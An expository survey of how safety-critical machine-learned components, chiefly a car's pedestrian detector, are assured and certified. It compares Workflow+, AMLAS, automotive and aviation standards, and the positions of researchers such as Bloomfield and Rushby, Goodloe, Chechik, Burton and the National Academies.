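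3. The engineers or their tools check the conditions. If a rating is missing or no reviewer has approved it, the check fails. Where the conditions hold, the claims that depend on them become part of the safety argument.
4. When somebody changes the braking force, a tool follows the recorded links from it. These lead to the rating for unwanted braking, the requirements that came from the rating, and the tests of those requirements. Engineers then redo whatever the change has affected.

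The fourth step allows incremental assurance, in which engineers update the safety argument without rebuilding all of it. This depends on good links, because a missing link can leave an outdated test in the safety case unnoticed, and too many links make engineers waste time on things the change did not affect. *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (Annable and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates such an analysis. The group also tries to keep the argument short. In the slides, one claim covers every hazard of a certain kind, and readers follow the links for details. *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2026) develops this into principles for deciding what belongs in an argument.

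Workflow+ organises evidence, but it does not by itself show that a learned model is safe. Annable, Bayzat and colleagues say in *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that it cannot ensure that a workflow takes account of safety, and that experts have to judge this. In their example, a severity rating counts as correct if it is present and a reviewer has approved it, although reviewers can be wrong. According to the 2024 slides, the framework did not yet contain any specific approach to safety, and both its support for families of vehicles and its partly automatic generation of arguments were unfinished.

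The definition of safety behind Workflow+ is surprising, given how long Wassyng had criticised certification by process. Diskin and colleagues consider a system acceptably safe if its maker has a good enough safety process for systems of that kind and has carried it out well enough. They count checks on the product as part of that process, and they argue that no finite list of measurements could capture the safety of something as complex as a modern car. The position is reasonable, but it relies on experience with similar systems, and there is little such experience for a new kind of learned component.

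### What happens when the detector is retrained

Wassyng and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they did not know how to show that a whole system was safe by showing that each part was safe, or whether this was even possible. Yet redoing a complete argument after every change was impractical. Engineers retrain learned models often, so incremental assurance would help them a great deal. The slides on updates do not discuss retraining, so one can only infer how Workflow+ would handle it.

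If the engineers retrain the pedestrian detector on snowy images, the tests of the camera and most of the hazard analysis remain valid, and the links in Workflow+ would help to confirm that. But retraining can alter any of the weights, so the links would flag every test result for the detector, not only those for snow. Many of the flags would be false alarms, and the engineers would have to repeat the tests to find out which.

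Engineers can repeat the tests on recorded images with little effort. But once they have used the failures in a set of test images to decide what to train next, that set no longer gives an independent check. They eventually need new images, which Workflow+ cannot supply.

### Six stages of evidence from York

Nor does Workflow+ settle what evidence a learned component needs. The University of York's six-stage method, AMLAS, addresses this directly. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, introduced it as a process with matching patterns for the safety argument. Paterson and colleagues explain it with a detector of stop signs. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, used it for the learned component of a system that brakes for pedestrians. With figures borrowed from the stop-sign example,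 the evidence for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | A description of the car and its surroundings, and a safety requirement, such as detecting any pedestrian in the car's path within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
| 2. Requirements | Figures for the model, such as a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in rain, fog and glare, and an expert review or simulation showing that they are strict enough |
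| 3. Data | Separate images for development, internal testing and verification, with checks that they meet the data requirements |
| 4. Learning | A log of design choices and the reasons for them, and results on the internal test images |
| 5. Verification | Results on images kept apart from development, with extra difficult cases, and mathematical proofs where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the car's own computer, and a record of assumptions to monitor on the road |

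Mean average precision combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates the objects. The sixth stage matters because the car may need a compressed version of the model, whose less precise weights can worsen its performance.

The third stage is very demanding. Paterson and colleagues list six features of the stop sign's surroundings, such as rain and glare, each with three or four levels. That makes 1,728 combinations, and they require images of every viable one. Thirty images of each combination would total nearly 52,000, and, as with snow, 30 would still be too few to show much about any one combination.

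### How AMLAS measures up to Wassyng's criteria

Wassyng gave his lecture before AMLAS appeared, so this comparison is an inference from his criteria. The evidence best supports his second claim, that the implementation complies with its requirements within a stated tolerance. The tolerance is explicit, the verification images are independent of development, and the engineers repeat the tests on the real hardware. But a score of 0.90 is an average, so if one pedestrian in a hundred in the images uses a wheelchair, a detector that never recognises wheelchair users can still pass easily. The difficult cases in the fifth stage would expose this only if someone had thought to include wheelchair users.

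Support for the first claim, that the requirements are correct and complete, is much weaker. Reviewers in the second stage can check whether the model's figures reflect the safety requirement. But AMLAS assumes that earlier work on the whole system has identified the right safety requirements, and Paterson and colleagues admit that an open environment is particularly hard to describe completely. They treat the data as an encoding of the specification, so the specification omits anyone who doesn't appear in the images.

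Monitoring can reveal some omissions later. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, a hazard that nobody had identified during design emerged only after deployment. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to go back to its hazard analysis, which is how the method should work.

AMLAS uses GSN, so some of Wassyng's objections to safety arguments carry over. But its structure is much less ad hoc because every team follows the same patterns, so regulators could learn where to look for weaknesses. Verification data that engineers gather with "an adversarial mindset" should also reduce confirmation bias. False confidence remains a danger because developers must explain why their data requirements are sufficient, yet Paterson and colleagues list how to justify such requirements from a safety perspective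 among their open questions. Two teams could therefore submit identical diagrams backed by very different reasoning, and a template in Wassyng's sense would need acceptance criteria to tell them apart.

AMLAS offers better traceability than an ordinary GSN diagram. It gives each document a letter and marks it on the argument, but the link may lead only to a whole document, such as a report on the system's architecture. Wassyng and colleagues wanted links to the specific item of evidence. A team could get these by entering AMLAS's 18 activities into a Workflow+ model as the required tasks. If the team later changed its rule for labelling people in wheelchairs, it could then follow the links straight to the images labelled under the old rule and to every test that used them.

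## Can current certification regimes accept machine learning, and where do other researchers differ?

In 2021, Askarpour and colleagues, with Wassyng as second author, wrote that current standards and practice "were not designed to cope with ML techniques". They considered ISO 26262 for cars and ISO 10218 for robots inadequate. They cited other researchers for this and did not identify which clauses fail in either standard.

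In the slides *Overview of Emerging Safety Standards*, General Motors researcher Ramesh (2024) describes ISO 26262 as dealing with random hardware failures and systematic software failures. The standard addresses failures such as a memory error that corrupts one of the pedestrian detector's weights and causes it to miss somebody. But if the detector misses a wheelchair user because the training images contained none, every part is still working as its makers built it.

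A second car standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that remain when nothing is faulty, because a function is inadequate or people misuse it. Askarpour and colleagues don't discuss it, so their verdict on the car industry is less complete than it sounds. Even so, when Ramesh prepared his slides, both standards dealt with AI only in appendices.

### What the new standards ask for

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in cars. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that needs less agreement than a full standard. In the draft that Ramesh described, ISO 26262 still governs faults such as the corrupted weight. For weaknesses like the missed wheelchair user, engineers analyse where the learned function performs badly and derive safety requirements from that analysis. They must also specify, check and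 maintain their data sets, and write an assurance argument that the AI system meets its safety requirements.

The last demand brings the industry closer to Wassyng's position, but it supports only his second claim, that the implementation complies with its requirements. Support for the first claim has to come from analysing weaknesses, and engineers can analyse only the weaknesses they think to look for.

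Guidance that applies across industries is less advanced. The National Academies reported in 2025 that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, identifies the main difficulties of using AI in functional safety. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft at the time. It should add requirements and validation methods that standards in several industries can build on.

In aviation, American and European standards committees are jointly writing a machine learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) explains that the committees want regulators to accept it as a way of complying with aviation regulations. The first issue covers only supervised, offline learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples and it stops learning before it enters service. This avoids the hardest version of the retraining problem,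 because the model in the aircraft stays the same as the one the regulator approved. In a 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov described the standard as still under development. The European Union's aviation safety agency opened a consultation on its own proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper on AI in 2024. It offers principles for developers to consider, but not an agreed procedure like the one that eventually allowed Darlington's software to run.

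Ramesh counted more than 100 guidelines and standards on AI, published or in preparation, and choosing among them now takes substantial work. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) wrote a position paper to help engineers argue which ones should apply to automated driving.

### Permission to sell or operate

Regulators have authorised products that use machine learning without waiting for these standards. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration's public list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries. Cars use machine learning too. Ramesh notes that General Motors' driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, uses a camera with a learned function. At the time, there were no common guidelines for developing such components, so car makers and suppliers relied on their own.

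These permissions are much weaker evidence of safety than Darlington's licence was. Many of the medical products advise a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies contrast this with the usual approach to safety-critical systems, where the developer must show before deployment that the system is safe without human intervention. A program that points out a possible tumour to a radiologist may deserve its authorisation, but that is little evidence of whether a detector can be trusted to brake a car by itself.

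Regulators also differ in how much of a safety system's development they see. The US aviation regulator generally gets involved early, while the road safety regulator more often does so near the end. Under a United Nations regulation, an automated lane-keeping system must pass a standard set of driving scenarios before it can receive type approval, the official permission to sell that type of vehicle. These tests are useful, but they cover only the scenarios their designers thought of.

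### The Consortium's two questions

Wassyng does not appear to have published a later judgement on machine learning, but the Software Certification Consortium, which he helped to found, has returned to the subject several times. Its *SCC Meeting 21 Program Agenda* (2023) includes a panel on whether machine-learned components are essential for autonomous vehicles and whether engineers who use them can assure the vehicles' safety at deployment and afterwards.

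The first question resembles the one Wassyng asked about his laundry robot, but the agenda doesn't show who wrote either question, and he was not on the panel. The panellists were Ramesh, Laure Millet of the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, and Shankar of the research institute SRI. Their answers do not seem to be public, but Ramesh's slides on standards show that he saw serious difficulties. He wrote that learned components come with "hardly any requirements" and that they perform poorly in situations missing from their training data.

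*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) points out that London's Docklands Light Railway already runs as an autonomous system and has a good safety record. Physical barriers control access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the trains, so the trains have far less to recognise than a car on a public street.

The Software Certification Consortium (2025) held another panel on the safety of AI-enabled systems, but again only the title and the panellists' names seem to be available. The Software Certification Consortium (2026) included a half-hour update on a planned book, whose contents also do not seem to be public. Wassyng was not listed as a speaker at any of these three meetings. By 2026, several of the talks were about using language models to develop critical software, which is a different problem from assuring a learned component in the finished product.

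### What engineers gain by understanding a system

Robin Bloomfield, who was on the 2025 panel, and John Rushby of SRI explain why it matters so much that nobody can read a learned component. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from how safe a self-driving car would have to be. The United States has slightly more than 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour at an average of 25 miles an hour. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the public to want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, which means a rate between 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. (Their own conversion to hours seems to contain a slip, but the corrected figures given here fit their conclusion better.) Aircraft makers face a similar target of about 10⁻⁹ an hour for catastrophic failures.

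Testing alone cannot demonstrate such a rate, just as it could not for the lane-centring system. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing.

Besides testing the system, aircraft makers understand how it works and have checked it against its requirements, so they may be 95% confident that it contains no dangerous fault. A statistical method called Conservative Bayesian Inference combines that confidence with the test results. After *n* hours without failure, engineers can expect about another 10*n* failure-free hours.

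They also don't need to cover the aircraft's whole lifetime at the start. If the first year of service adds up to 100,000 hours across a small fleet, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, and ten copies of the system could complete them in six weeks. Each year of service without failure then adds evidence for the next, when the fleet is larger.

Engineers have no comparable reason to be 95% confident in a learned component at the outset, so Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the method may not apply to it. The method roughly quantifies the benefit of Wassyng's advice not to rely on testing alone, since the other evidence can make each hour of testing count ten times as much. Its weak point is the 95% figure, which is an expert judgement that nobody can measure directly.

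Their remedy is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler protective systems, which they call guards. Deployment would be justified if the guards made the whole system safe with few or no assumptions about the learned component. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add that a component with only weak assurance generally needs another to compensate for it. They compare fixing an AI model by adjusting the model itself to having a fox guard the henhouse.

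Wassyng would agree with most of this, and the three also agree about where danger usually comes from. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify software against its specification. They attribute the software-related disasters to poor validation of requirements, citing the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger an automatic system. This strongly supports Wassyng's view that validation is the more neglected job.

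Researchers differ more on what to do when the protective system itself has to recognise pedestrians. Wassyng gives no answer for that case in his lecture. Bloomfield and Rushby would allow protective systems that use machine learning, with simpler ones behind them, and would use different kinds of components so that they don't all fail together.

How much a second detector helps depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same person only once in a million encounters. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 is of a kind that neither detector saw in training, and both always miss that kind, joint misses are at least 100 times as frequent. Even with two detectors, it is still necessary to check which kinds of pedestrian are missing from the training images.

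### Waiting for a specification

Goodloe takes a stricter position in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, arguing that engineers should concentrate on systems for which they have "actionable specifications", meaning requirements precise enough to check. A specification usually gives a starting condition ψ and a result φ. A program is correct if it finishes with φ true whenever it starts with ψ true. Engineers can write such a specification for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which they already know how to build conventionally, and then test a learned version against it.

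Nobody can yet formally specify what it means to have recognised a pedestrian, so Goodloe leaves perception to basic research, except in systems whose other components can keep them safe, if engineers can specify what those components must do. This position is closest to Wassyng's first claim and has the biggest drawback, since it would keep most self-driving cars off ordinary roads for now.

Goodloe's best hope is topological data analysis, a branch of mathematics that looks for stable shapes in large data sets. If such a shape captured something real about pedestrians, engineers could require the detector's output to be consistent with it. But the shape would come from the images in the data set, so it might still fail to account for people who don't appear in them.

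### Arguing openly about what nobody knows

Other researchers would let engineers go ahead without a full specification, provided that they use the safety argument to disclose the gaps. Marsha Chechik, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was on the 2025 panel, has proposed with colleagues that developers organise their work around the assurance case and use it to record and reduce uncertainty. Like Wassyng, they complain that most assurance cases have an ad hoc structure and give people false confidence.

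Their example is a system that helps keep a car in its lane. Let *A* and *B* be the claims that engineers have dealt with each of two hazards, *C* the claim that no other hazard matters, and *S* the claim that the system is safe. The argument then has the form *C* ⇒ ((*A* ∧ *B*) ⇒ *S*), which means that if no other hazard matters, dealing with these two is enough. Many safety arguments leave *C* unstated. When it is stated, it needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can see that much of the doubt is about *C*.

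For the pedestrian detector, *C* might be the claim that the test images include every kind of pedestrian the car will meet. Chechik and colleagues would accept a system once its developers had reduced the uncertainty enough to satisfy a standard, the company's own rules or an assessor. Their method would improve most safety cases, but for this detector it might mainly show that nobody can support *C*.

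Simon Burton puts more weight on what happens after release. He led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, according to AcademicJobs' profile *Simon Burton*, and co-wrote the lane-centring case study. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd accept that some uncertainty will remain when a system enters service. They want its makers to combine measurements with reasoned argument and to keep revising the safety case as they learn more.

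Wassyng's work on incremental assurance would suit this, because it is meant to make each revision manageable. But his first claim calls for complete requirements, while Burton treats completeness as something engineers approach over time. A regulator who followed Burton would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate on the first day of use, when passengers and pedestrians are already at risk.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has tried to turn such arguments into a standard. He was the main technical contributor to UL 4600, which sets out how to judge autonomous products through a safety case. According to the National Academies, it requires evidence and logical reasoning for every safety claim. In the abstract of his 2023 talk *"AI" and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman warned that machine learning lacks deep understanding and copes badly with surprises, and that testing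 alone cannot assure its safety. All of this fits Wassyng's views closely. Koopman's 2026 talk to the Consortium was about an "accountability crisis", which suggests that he also cares who is held responsible for a failure, a question that Wassyng's two claims do not answer.

### Proof before deployment, evidence after it

The National Academies report gives the most critical assessment of current technology. Its committee found that learned components now "fall short of safety-critical standards", because training sacrifices performance in rare situations to improve it in common ones. The committee wants developers to divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and to verify the component's accuracy in each. Mathematical proof is unlikely to provide this verification soon, since the National Academies judge current verification methods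 to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models.

In response to Wassyng's first claim, the committee also suggests that several teams write the requirements independently and compare them. If one team lists wheelchair users and another does not, the comparison exposes the omission. Good agreement is a sign that the requirements are valid, though teams with similar training could easily overlook the same people.

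A harder problem is getting the system to detect when it has met something new. The committee wants every learned component to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to handle. Engineers need novel examples to test the alarm, but they will usually want to train on any they collect, after which the examples are no longer novel. They can hold some back, but they can't know before deployment whether those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the car will meet.

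Yet the same committee says manufacturers should demonstrate that a system is safe enough before it is allowed into broad use. These positions are compatible only if a stage of narrow use comes first, and the committee suggests something similar when it compares deployment to research on human subjects. In that research, an independent board must review the plans before an experiment and again as the work proceeds. Bloomfield and Rushby's year-by-year method is similar, but it depends on strong confidence at the start, which a learned component lacks.

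The committee would also like a kind of driving test, in which a car must demonstrate skills to a qualified observer in different light and weather. Goodloe explains that a test that works for people may not work for software, because a human licence often also requires a minimum age and sometimes years of supervised practice, and examiners rely on a general maturity that no one knows how to specify or build into a machine. The committee accepts that test tracks can't cover enough conditions and would add detailed simulations.

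The committee wants manufacturers of deployed systems to report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body. That body would publish its findings, and manufacturers would have to upgrade their systems to remove the causes. These reports would probably reveal omissions that every earlier check had missed. But upgrading a learned component often means retraining it, with all the new testing that requires.
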